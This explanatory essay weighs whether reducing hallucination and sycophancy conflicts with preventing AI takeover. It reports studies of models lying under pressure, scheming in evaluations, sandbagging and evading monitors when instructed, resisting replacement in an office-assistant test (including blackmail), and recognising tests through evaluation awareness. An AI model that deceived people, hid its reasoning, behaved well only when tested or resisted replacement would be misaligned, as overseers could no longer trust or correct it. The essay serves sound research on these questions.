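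A specific countermeasure would have to address this problem directly. Cotra's examples included giving a model feedback on its internal computation as well as its behaviour, and developing supervision that reliably keeps up with a model's abilities so that the model cannot find ways to deceive its supervisors. In 2022 she saw no strong evidence that such supervision was feasible. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, her colleague Holden Karnofsky agreed that countermeasures could be hard to find but rejected the view that humanity is doomed if very powerful AI comes soon.

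Cotra's scenario supports the third premise for companies like Magma. She assumed a naive safety effort as a starting point for discussion and did not claim that real companies would make one. If a company reduced hallucination and also inspected its models' internals for signs of deception, the third premise would depend on how well the inspection worked. Jha and colleagues allow for this when they write that people worried about takeover may object to lower hallucination rates unless specific countermeasures come with them.

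### The argument in reverse

A similar argument applies to interventions that limit capabilities. Suppose developers remove an ability that a misaligned system could use to gain power. The same ability may be useful to people or prevent some social harm. If nothing makes up for the loss, and no other measure would protect as well against takeover while leaving the ability in place, the intervention helps prevent takeover but harms social alignment.

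In Cotra's essay, for example, Alex can play the training game only because it has *situational awareness*: it knows what it is, how Magma trained it and what situation it is in, and can act on that knowledge. Magma could try to keep Alex ignorant by censoring everything that might reveal its situation, but Cotra thought this would drastically reduce the model's economic value. A model that automates AI research has to understand how people train models, and human evaluators will probably want an assistant that knows it is an AI system.

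This is not quite the mirror argument, because economic value is not the same as social benefit. But some of the loss would be social, since a model that doesn't know it is a language model cannot warn a patient that it has never examined anyone.

### Sycophancy

Jha and colleagues examine *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a user believes he has invented a perpetual motion machine. A sycophantic chatbot praises the design, helps him write to investors, and reinforces his delusion over several weeks. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 *New York Times* report of a delusional spiral with a chatbot.

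They mention two remedies. Developers could give the model better access to facts, so that it can more easily push back when a user is wrong, or train it to decline requests for help developing pseudoscientific theories.

Better access to facts might conflict with takeover prevention because it could increase the model's situational awareness. The size of the increase depends on which facts the model can access. A physics textbook would help the model explain why the machine cannot work, but would contain almost nothing about the model's own training. Unrestricted web search might turn up articles about the model, its developer and the developer's tests. The developer could block those pages and keep the textbook, in which case the fourth premise fails.

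Training the model to decline when a user presents a delusion, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, mainly changes its behaviour and adds no facts. The model must still be able to identify delusions, and a refusal may help the user less than an explanation of what is wrong with the design. But a model that praises such a design may already have the information that perpetual motion is impossible. If so, developers should reduce its tendency to please users rather than improve its access to facts.

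Both remedies also raise a concern unrelated to AI takeover. A chatbot that corrects millions of people gives its developer influence over what they believe. Jha and colleagues note that someone who fears this concentration of power might prefer a non-judgemental model that doesn't push back, but such a model could leave the man with his machine worse off. This is a conflict within social alignment, like the one over accurate facial recognition. Jha and colleagues present the whole example as an argument and report no measurements of these effects.

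The example also shows how easily the second premise becomes trivial, since almost any competence would help a misaligned system a little. Better spelling would make its emails to its overseers more convincing, but no one opposes better spelling for that reason. A competence matters to the argument only if it makes a real difference to what the system could do or hide.

Cotra's own reasoning suggests that small gains in situational awareness may matter little in the long run. She expected that a model as capable as Alex would find the fact that it is a machine learning model about as obvious as the fact that dropped objects fall. If she was right, a remedy for sycophancy that teaches today's chatbot slightly more about itself would give a future Alex only knowledge it would have worked out anyway. The remedy could still lead less capable models to scheme earlier than they otherwise would.

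### Opposed effects and competition for resources

Two research programmes can also conflict because they compete for the same money, staff or public attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the whole dispute between AI ethics and AI safety as a struggle over scarce resources. A common complaint is that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that people already suffer.

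Competition for resources is a real conflict, but it differs from the conflict in the four premises. It would disappear if both programmes had all the money and staff they wanted. If reducing hallucination makes models better at scheming, that problem would remain, and generous funding might even make it worse. Only *opposed effects* like this, where the same intervention helps one aim and harms the other, could make the aims themselves incompatible.

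Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, measured something close to opposed effects. They used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written set of principles, its constitution, and researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. They compared three constitutions:

- a generic one, which asks the model to be helpful and harmless;
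- a "virtuous" one inspired by Aristotle, which encourages autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence;
- a "subordinate" one, which tells the model to accept human authority and leave its ultimate goals to humans.

One set of tests measured whether the models would help with harmful requests, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. Another measured traits that would be dangerous in a much more capable system. For these, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements about wanting power or avoiding oversight. They also had the models act as an office assistant that learns from staff emails that the organisation plans to replace it or require approval for its actions, and recorded how often the assistant acted against the decision.

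When Del Pinal and colleagues took a model with generic safety training and trained it further to be subordinate, it endorsed fewer of the dangerous statements but became significantly more likely to help with harmful requests. Their explanation is that a model that obeys people against its own judgement will also obey people with bad intentions. Further training on the virtuous constitution increased the dangerous traits, but the model's responses to harmful requests stayed about as safe or became safer.

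The subordinate training fits the pattern of opposed effects because it reduced traits associated with takeover and made misuse easier. But it was meant to change the models' propensities, so it doesn't show that making a model more competent has opposed effects. The measure of dangerous traits is also broad. For an office assistant, it counted blackmail but also just asking the employer to reconsider.

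The result also doesn't establish the fourth premise. The generic models handled harmful requests about as well as the virtuous ones and showed fewer dangerous traits, so the generic constitution was better than the virtuous one on these two measures. Another constitution might reduce the dangerous traits as much as subordination does without making misuse easier. Moreover, subordination makes misuse easier only in comparison with a model that has had better safety training. Before any safety training, one of the base models gave unsafe answers to 96% of the harmful requests, and training on any of the three constitutions tended to lower that rate.

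### Separate communities

Jha and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) to support their view that alignment research has separate branches. The paper studies co-authorship, though Jha and colleagues describe it as a study of citations. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified papers and authors by their keywords, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

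That figure may make the camps look more separate than they are. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network used keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two camps, and conclude that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few people have many co-authors, rather than because of the split between safety and ethics.

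Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 163 papers engaged with the other field in any depth or combined its concerns with their own, and 32 of those confronted it outright.

None of this can show that the two agendas have opposed effects. Dentists and cardiologists seldom write papers together, but their goals don't conflict. Jha and colleagues themselves say that Roytburg and Miller's analysis cannot settle whether the two communities' ideals are in tension. Isolation could make the communities' aims look more opposed than they are if neither knows of methods that would serve both.

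### Convergence in practice

One objection is that the two aims may rarely conflict in practice, even if they could in principle. Jha and colleagues find this plausible enough to concede that data filtering and evaluation by outsiders could serve both aims. Outside evaluators can look for systems that work against human interests, hidden flaws planted by a dishonest developer, and unreliable products released too soon.

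Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the objection some further support by finding that both fields work on making AI systems intelligible, improving benchmarks and preventing misuse. But the fields can still disagree about the topics they share. They meet most directly over how to give AI systems human values, which papers written to confront the other field discuss about as often as papers written to bridge the gap. Some researchers use safety methods to build ethical principles into models, while others doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

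Jha and colleagues reply that even outside evaluation can go wrong. An official who cares about social harms might end up commissioning tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, while one who fears takeover might get an audit of demographic bias. This is a good reason to state clearly what an audit is for, but it shows misdirected effort rather than one kind of safety work undermining the other. Testing a model for bias does not make takeover more likely, and with enough time and money evaluators could do both.

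They also say that anyone who claims the aims are broadly complementary should give a positive argument for it, and that they have found none in the published literature. Their own claim of conflict needs the same support. They leave to future research how often reducing hallucination increases abilities useful for scheming, and whether greater situational awareness goes with a greater capacity for *sandbagging* (deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test). Until someone measures these effects, it isn't safe to assume either broad conflict or broad harmony. The fourth premise is probably the weakest in general, because it requires that no alternative exists, and a single good alternative would refute it.

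### Facts and values

Another objection is that the dispute is purely about values, not a conflict between technical priorities. Jha and colleagues answer that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one must find it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. This fits the earlier observation by Bristow and colleagues that people near the "Ethics" and "Alignment" stereotypes differ over how likely uncontrollable AI agents are.

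The reply is largely right. If takeover is practically impossible, the danger in the second premise will never arise, and there is no reason to hold back a model that misleads fewer people. Evidence about whether takeover is possible could therefore resolve many disputes over particular interventions without anyone changing their values.

But "must" is too strong, because a researcher could take the risk of takeover seriously and still think that present work can do little about it, or could give more weight to people whom AI is harming now. Two people who both put the chance of takeover at 1% could disagree about whether to release a medical chatbot that misleads fewer patients but is slightly better at hiding its goals.

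## Reducing false statements

Training a medical chatbot to mislead fewer patients could also make it better at hiding its goals, depending on how its developers do it. They could teach it more medicine, train it to admit when it isn't sure, or connect it to a medical library. The conflict argument's second premise, that the same competence would help a misaligned system, is much more plausible for some of these methods than for others.

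### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such errors first to pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't. A model that has never read a person's birthday can still learn that a date usually follows "was born on", so it produces a date.

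Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a pile in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Let the model sort them by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ.

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often statements are true, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays the model has never read, sorting valid dates from erroneous ones is little better than chance, so the sorting error is close to one half and nearly every date the model writes is wrong.

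The paper also estimates how common such gaps are. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's idea that when a sample contains many things only once, it probably leaves out many others.

This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But that proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would seem to count too.

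Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference.

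In the earlier example, a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and gets 5 of the other 40 right if it guesses.

| Scoring rule | Score if it guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 65 | 60 |
| 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for "I don't know" | 30 | 60 |

Under the first rule, a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess. Under the second, guessing halves the score.

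Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and would set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. In the example, guesses succeed only one time in eight, so any penalty above a seventh of a point is enough to make guessing a bad strategy. The researchers want the established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a few special tests of hallucination can't outweigh all the others that reward it.

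### What each remedy adds to the model

One way to reduce false statements is to give the model more knowledge or better reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with what was then the company's largest model, says that scaling up pretraining reduces hallucination. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of public facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 19%, while the older GPT-4o answered 28% correctly and hallucinated on 52%. Better reasoning helps the model avoid other errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

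The second premise is most plausible here. A scheming model would benefit from knowing more about computers and institutions, and from being able to reason through a long plan. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, would be of little use in a takeover, but a developer who scales up pretraining to make the model more accurate about them also improves many of its other capabilities.

Another remedy is to improve how a model handles its own uncertainty. This adds a skill only if the model couldn't already tell what it knows, and there is some evidence that models already can. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

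A better sense of its own limits might help a scheming model evade a monitor, because the model has to judge which deceptions it can get away with. It is unclear whether practice with factual questions would improve that judgement. Saying "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday does not itself help a model evade a monitor. A habit of abstaining could give a scheming model a plausible excuse for withholding an answer it knows, but it would not give the model a new ability.

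When a model abstains by saying "I don't know", a patient isn't misled but still has no answer. The fourth premise says that no other intervention gives the same benefit without the added competence. Training the model to abstain may be a good enough alternative to refute this premise if the social harm is misinformation, but not if the harm is that patients can't get medical advice.

The remaining remedy is to let the model look facts up, as WebGPT did. This adds little to the model itself, and developers can remove the tool later. As with the remedies for sycophancy, the danger depends on what the model can reach. A closed medical library would be much less useful to a scheming model than an open browser, which might let it send messages. Search also does not prevent all false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing,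 and that search may not help with counting letters.

A model with a search tool can also make a new kind of false statement, by implying that it looked something up when it didn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool is unavailable and the model should say so. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

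The takeover objection is thus strongest against adding knowledge and reasoning, and weakest against training a model to abstain. Objecting to "reducing hallucination" in general means objecting to several different methods at once.

### Mistakes and lies

A model can also say something false when it has the right answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical chatbot that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The chatbot could make this same statement for three different reasons. It may lack accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have seen evidence against the claim but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may mislead the user to further a goal, such as keeping them engaged.

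Shi and colleagues call the first two cases *behavioural deception* and the last *strategic deception*. They use "deception" for any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, so hallucination counts. They treat the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, and a single output may fit either explanation. Their taxonomy also sorts deception by its subject, such as the outside world or the model's own abilities, and by its method (fabrication, omission, or true statements that mislead).

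Shi and colleagues expect better calibration and different training signals to reduce behavioural deception. For strategic deception, they recommend constraining a model's objectives, detecting when its goals diverge from the intended ones, and limiting its situational awareness. Because these remedies differ, a developer could nearly eliminate hallucination without reducing scheming.

Existing tests might not reveal this. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission, and three touch on true but misleading statements. A model that deceives strategically may prefer such statements because they are the hardest to catch, so a low hallucination rate is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming.

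*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The paper defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. It counts a model as inaccurate if the model believes something false, and as lying if the model states something it doesn't believe, intending someone to accept it as true.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in neutral terms, and ask two more questions if it is a true-or-false claim. They also give the model a prompt that pressures it to lie, for instance because a false figure would help a grant proposal. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include defending an earlier falsehood and continuing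 a draft that contains one. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program checks whether the answer under pressure matches the belief shown in the neutral answers.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in about 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 27%. Many of the other responses were evasive, and none of the leading models they compared was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

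Some of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief can't count as lying, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. The benchmark also assumes intent to mislead from the design of its scenarios and doesn't check for it in the model. A model that puts a false figure in a grant proposal because its instructions pressure it to may be too obedient rather than scheming. Still, when the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time.

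The same paper tested two ways to make models more honest without teaching them any facts. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by about 12 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 9 for Llama-2-13B, two older models from Meta. Training the models' internal activity to resemble what honest prompts produce raised the score by about 7 and 13 points, respectively. Neither method came close to eliminating lies. But people who care about misinformation and people who fear scheming both have reason to want such methods, and the second premise gives no obvious reason to oppose them.

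### Hallucination rates since 2025

Hallucination did not fall steadily as models improved. In April 2025, two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates for both models than GPT-4.5's. The last column below applies the rule that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, assuming both percentages are shares of all questions.

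| Model | Correct on PersonQA | Hallucinated | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | −24 |
| GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | −12 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It found that o3 tended to make more claims than its predecessor o1, and so made more correct ones and more false ones. On the same assumption, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37% of the questions, and o3 to only 8%. o3 scores higher than o1 on accuracy alone, but slightly lower with the penalty for false answers. Better reasoning may have fixed letter counting, but o3 still guessed about people.

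Jha and colleagues cite this rise as a possible example of conflict between getting a model to do what developers want and keeping it from doing what they don't want. A similar change appeared in 2026. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false.

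The best rates are nevertheless much lower by late 2026. OpenAI reports hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the launch announcement briefly showed 2% and 9.4% before the original figures returned. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that the system card barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions. It's unclear how these rates compare with the PersonQA figures from 2025.

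AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, allows a better comparison between companies. Its main index rewards correct answers and penalises hallucinations but not refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By late 2026, the highest scores were 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

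Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers correct, but only the third-highest index. If the index is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and Gemini 4 Carbon no more than about 12%, since its accuracy was no higher than 66%. The most accurate model therefore didn't give the fewest wrong answers, which suggests that developers can still reduce false statements a good deal without adding knowledge.

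### Measuring the effect on scheming

Jha and colleagues did not determine how often reducing hallucination makes models better at scheming, and comparing released models gives only a rough idea. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gave several released models goals to pursue in situations where scheming was the most effective strategy. GPT-4o scored lowest, GPT-4.5 higher and o1 higher still, while o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1.

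These results look a little like the feared pattern, in which models that hallucinate less scheme more. GPT-4o hallucinated most and schemed least, and o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than o1 and schemed less. But OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 and o1 hallucinated at almost the same rate, and o1 still scored higher on scheming. These models also differ in size, training and reasoning, any of which could explain the results.

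GPT-6 Astra is an even more mixed case. It made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and misrepresented its work on coding tasks about a quarter as often. But it also has more control over its chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests and evade monitoring, it could do so undetected. OpenAI changed far too much between the two models for this to show that reducing hallucination made Astra better at hiding its behavior.

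A better experiment would start with several copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy on more facts and reasoning problems, train another to abstain when unsure, and give a third a search tool. A control copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated material. The researchers would adjust each remedy until it halved the number of false statements. Each copy would also have to keep at least 90% of its original correct answers, because otherwise a model could pass by always saying "I don't know".

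They would then instruct every copy to carry out a hidden task while a monitor watched. Because the instruction is given openly, this mainly tests ability, as when Apollo told o3 to sabotage another AI system. MASK could separately measure whether the copies had become more or less willing to lie.

Suppose the control copy completed the hidden task undetected in 20% of attempts, the copy with more knowledge in 30%, the copy that abstains in 20%, and the copy with search in 24% with its tool and 20% without. These invented results would support the second premise for added knowledge but not for abstaining, and would show that the added risk from search disappears when developers remove the tool. The starting model would already have to succeed at some of the hidden tasks, because a weak model might fail all of them before and after every remedy.

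## What a model knows about itself and its situation

A model can hide a task from a monitor only if it knows it is being monitored. That knowledge is part of situational awareness, and Jha and colleagues worry that more situational awareness would help a misaligned model scheme. But people also want a chatbot to know that it is an AI, so that it doesn't, for example, tell a patient it went to medical school.

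### The parts of situational awareness

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes the term "situational awareness" from Cotra's essay about the imaginary company Magma. The paper uses it to mean a model's skill at working out which of its abstract knowledge applies to itself, and choosing actions based on that knowledge.

*Taken out of context* (2023) sets a stricter standard. A model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, and recognise which of these stages it is in. It must also apply this knowledge to itself. A man with amnesia could know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know how language models get good scores on safety tests but fail to use this knowledge because it doesn't know that it is a language model.

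*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) uses a looser definition, which requires a model to know facts about itself, draw inferences about its situation and act on them. Dividing these abilities more finely helps in comparing the two agendas, because each ability has different benefits and dangers.

| Part | Benefit to society | Danger if the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that it is an AI | It doesn't claim a body, a past or a profession | It can work out that developers might retrain it or shut it down |
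| Knowing its limits | It hands hard cases to a person | It attempts only the deceptions it can carry off |
| Knowing the date and setting | It doesn't give outdated advice, or treat a child like a nurse | It learns who is watching and what it has access to |
| Telling a test from real use | It doesn't call a real ambulance during a drill | It can behave well only when tested |
| Acting on any of these | The other benefits become real | The other dangers become real |

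*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a model choosing between actions benefits from understanding its own capabilities, since it can then infer which action is more likely to succeed. This understanding is useful for almost any purpose, and applies equally to reading an X-ray and to copying itself onto another computer. It also overlaps with the calibration that reduces hallucination, and it is hard to see how developers could provide it for harmless uses only.

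The date is easier to handle because developers can write it into the prompt without training the model to work it out. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, so a model that assumes no time has passed may recommend a drug that regulators have since withdrawn. The date alone would be of little use to a scheming model, although a wrong date in an invented scenario might reveal that the scenario is a test.

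A model's ability to tell a test from real use has the worst balance of benefit to risk. The public gains little from it, except during drills. It could seriously undermine efforts to prevent takeover, because those efforts rely on tests to find out what a model would do.

### Looking for the signal inside a model

Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. They can ask a model whether it is being tested, but the model may not answer honestly, or may hold information it can't put into words. Many therefore examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. It computes them in successive layers, each using the output of the one before.

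*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, reports on 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave each model 203 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested a test and the other suggested ordinary use. At each layer they subtracted the average activations for ordinary use from the average for tests. This gave them a direction, v, which they scaled to length 1. Such a direction is called a *linear probe*, and the score of any new prompt with activations a is

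score = a · v,

which measures how far the activations lie in the "test" direction. They then scored 400 other prompts and kept the best layer for each model.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If three test prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three ordinary prompts score 6, 3 and 2, the test prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A useless probe has an AUROC of about 0.5.

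Chaudhary and colleagues found that the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 grew with model size as a power law:

distance = c × Nᵏ,

where N is the number of parameters and c and k are constants. Every tenfold increase in size then multiplies the distance by the same factor. They hope to use this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But the distance can never exceed 0.5, so the law has to break down at some size.

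There are also reasons to doubt the law within the range the paper studied. The main analysis left out Alibaba's Qwen models, citing signs that they had seen benchmark data in training, and their results did not rise with size. The paper names only ten models in the four families it kept, so the count of 15 may include Qwen. Larger models usually have more layers, so using only each model's best layer gives them more chances of a high score by chance. The paper also scores probes by how far their AUROC is from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.2, which ranks most pairs the wrong way round, counts as much as one with 0.8.

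### What a probe score leaves open

A high AUROC shows that a model's activations contain information that separates one set of prompts from the other, but not what that information is or whether the model uses it.

Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as multiple choice, while people write to chatbots more loosely. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting layout alone. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by having another model rewrite real users' requests in a benchmark layout. A standard probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the free-form test prompts. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout made almost no difference.

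Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of layout and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and detected every free-form test prompt, which suggests that the model represents purpose separately from layout. However, the free-form test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, and the probe had trained on other examples from it, so it may have learned to recognise the collection instead.

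*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested the power law with more model sizes per family. Manek used the same kind of probe on 11 models and asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. The table gives the results for eight of them. A depth of 0% is the start of the network and 100% is the last layer. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

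| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 89% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 30% | 51% |
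| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 38% | 51% |

As models get larger, the AUROC goes up and down in the Qwen 2.5 family and falls in the Gemma family. Manek's results show that the law doesn't hold for every model family. They don't show that the earlier measurements were wrong, because Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis and tested other generations of Gemma and Llama. The probe is also a poor guide to what a model can report. The smallest Llama has the clearest signal but does no better than guessing when asked, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions.

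In both Qwen and Gemma, the best layer for probing moves from near the end of the network toward the beginning as models grow. Manek suggests that larger models may represent "this is a test" more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, but grants that probes can't settle the question. It seems at least as likely that the early signal comes mostly from vocabulary, because 2% of the way through a network, the model has hardly begun to relate the words of a prompt to one another. Either way, Manek reasonably advises test designers to make the wording of their tests realistic, since making the tasks harder may do little to disguise them.

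### Several abilities under one name

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) reports eight experiments on up to 37 open models. Asked to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for humans. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, and fine-tuning a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

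The researchers then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models, including how well a model sorts transcripts, how well it does so when layout no longer reveals the answer, and how strong the signal is in its activations. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at sorting transcripts changed their behaviour less when the researchers reworded the framing of a harmful request (a rank correlation of −0.79). Model size does not explain this, since the correlation was still −0.77 after adjusting for it.

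This is nearly the opposite of the feared pattern, in which the models best at recognising tests would change their behaviour most. Other results from the same paper also don't fit the simple account that models behave better in tests. On average, models complied with 18% of harmful requests. This fell to 13% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect, but it also fell, to 12%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. When the researchers directly altered the activations of one Llama model, pushing them toward "test" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and pushing them toward "real use" made it less likely.

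*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what a probe detects in models' activations with what the models write. In all six models studied, a probe distinguished tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model treated the conversation as a test. Prompts with the strongest probe signal were hardly more likely to produce such a sign. In four of the six models, a randomly chosen direction in the activations predicted these signs at least as well as the probe. A monitor that only reads answers would therefore miss most of what the probe detects, though it is uncertain how much of that is awareness.

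The same researchers followed two Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training. The signal was already there after pretraining. It grew clearer during the first round of fine-tuning and then stayed almost the same, and the probe's direction was practically unchanged at every later stage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 0.5% after pretraining to 3.7% after that first round. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, and to 6.1% in the final version.

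Both papers find that the ordinary fine-tuning that makes a model useful to the public also makes it better at recognising tests or makes the signal clearer. Developers trying to make a model useful may cause this without intending to.

### Raising one part without another

If the parts of situational awareness can be separated, the fourth premise of the conflict argument fails in many cases, because developers could provide the socially useful parts and leave out the dangerous one. They could teach a chatbot that it is an AI and which tasks it does badly, and put the date in its prompt, without teaching it how safety researchers design their tests. They might also remove text about AI safety from its training data.

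The evidence for this is weaker than the title of Nayan and colleagues' paper might suggest. All six of their measures concern tests and real use, not whether a model knows its limits or knows that it is an AI, so the study divides up one row of the first table above and doesn't cover the others. A weak correlation across models also doesn't show that developers can raise one ability in a given model without changing another. For example, scores in French and mathematics might be unrelated across a group of pupils, but a good night's sleep could still improve both.

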